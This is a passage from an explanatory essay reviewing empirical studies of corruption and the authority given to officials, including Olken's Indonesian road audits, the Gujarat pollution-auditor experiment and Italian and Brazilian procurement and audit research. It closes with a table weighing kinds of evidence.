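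In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Officials could steal by billing for rocks they never bought or labour that villagers had donated. After the villages had received funding but before building began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that government auditors would certainly examine the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. In a separate random draw, he chose villages where hundreds of people in each would receive invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, in some cases with an anonymous comment form.

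Because the draws were independent, Olken could use every village to measure both the effect of audits and the effect of public participation. The bakery study would treat ability and authority in the same way. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials in one village might have worried if auditors were visiting the next.

Olken estimated what each road had actually cost to build and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Nobody had told the villagers that the engineers were coming. Some material always goes missing even in honest building, so Olken's team built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

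In villages without the promised audits, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing. The audits reduced this by about eight percentage points. For the roads alone, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 17 points, so even a study of this size can be imprecise. Inviting more people to the meetings had little effect on average.

Olken also checked whether the audits had simply led to more skilful building. The firmness of the surface and the shape of the rocks depend on skill but cost little, so a thief gains hardly anything by skimping on them. Controlling for these features did not change the result. A study of able agents needs a similar check to separate disloyalty from incompetence.

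The audits also led officials to give more of the jobs to their own relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. If abler agents are quicker to find another way to profit, a study that measures only one kind of loss will understate the losses they cause. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly breaches of procedure such as missing receipts, so their reports would have been a poor measure of loss.

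*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies agents who check on others. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who reported the factories' pollution to the regulator. Under this system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit.

The researchers divided 473 factories at random, and half kept the old system. For the other half, they assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution.

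Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Comparing each auditor's work under the two systems gave a similar result, so a difference in ability or character between the two groups of auditors can't explain the improvement. But the reforms were introduced together, so the lotteries can't show how much each one contributed. Olken avoided this problem by using independent draws.

The Gujarat design could address the dispute about ability if the auditors also took an ability test beforehand. The researchers assigned auditors to factories by lottery, so test scores would have let them compare the false reports of abler and less able auditors at similar factories. Comparing the two systems would then have shown whether ability matters more when auditors have more to gain by lying.

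### When researchers can't run the lottery

The next best evidence comes from rule changes that give the same staff more or less authority. In Italy, public works contracts above a certain value must go to an open auction, while officials have some say in which firms they invite to bid on smaller ones. Contracts just above and just below the limit should otherwise be much alike. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* compared them and showed that discretion makes the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, though the outcomes measured were no worse. A study like this can go wrong if officials set a contract's value just under the limit to keep their discretion, and abler officials might do so more often.

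Another Italian study comes close to the two-by-two table. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) examines a reform that gave officials more discretion over municipal contracts. More of the contracts then went to firms with a local politician among their shareholders or administrators, and the winning firms were less productive. These effects occurred mainly in lower-quality agencies.

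Broad authority did the most harm when less capable officials held it, which is the opposite of the pattern in the bakery table. But an earlier abstract for *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* describes the places where this happened as having both less competent officials and more corruption. The reform didn't assign competence at random, so dishonesty could account for the whole difference. Gatti, in *Procurement, Greater Discretion Does Not Equal Greater Corruption*, describes similar findings from a different research team, in which more discretion raised the risk of corruption only in settings that were already vulnerable.

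Studies in which the staff stays the same leave out the people whom greater authority would attract to the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about an experiment with government purchasing officers, notes that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people. Broad authority could therefore appear harmless in an experiment but prove harmful ten years later.

Comparisons within one post hold authority roughly constant, but the people who hold the post may differ. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audit reports to compare Brazilian mayors who could stand for re-election with those who had reached their term limit. Both groups held the same office but had different incentives, and the mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less. Mayors in their last term have won twice and have more experience, so they may be abler politicians on average,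 and researchers have to separate the effect of ability from that of the term limit.

Another advantage of Brazil's audits is that the government chooses municipalities at random, so honest and uneventful places are as likely to enter the data as scandalous ones. Random selection also let researchers measure the effect of the audits themselves. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

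The weakest of these options is to estimate what existing records leave out. One way is to use a sudden increase in scrutiny, like the one after Arthur Andersen's collapse, and another is to compare two independent searches. Suppose one inspector finds 40 thefts and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's cases, so the 30 are presumably half of a total of 60. This assumes that thefts the first inspector misses are no harder than others for the second to find. Well-hidden thefts break that assumption and make the estimate too low. If abler agents hide their thefts better, the estimate will understate their thefts the most.

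### What each kind of evidence can inform

| Evidence | Reading it can inform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single case | What is possible, including a minimum for the worst case | Gives no rate |
| Random assignment of agents and authority | Mean, and how ability and authority interact | Too small to count rare disasters |
| Rule change with the same staff | Mean effect of authority | Ability does not vary at random |
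| Comparison within one post | Mean, with authority roughly fixed | The people in the post may differ in other ways |
| Estimate of undetected cases | Corrected mean or rate | Needs a separate catch rate for abler agents |
| Quantile regression | Tail, within the range of the data | Misses disasters rarer than those in the sample |
| Extreme-value model | Tail, beyond the data | Small and huge losses may have different causes |
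| Near misses | Chance of disaster | Abler agents may turn more of them into disasters |
| Stress test | Propensity in rare situations | Agents may behave differently when they suspect a test |
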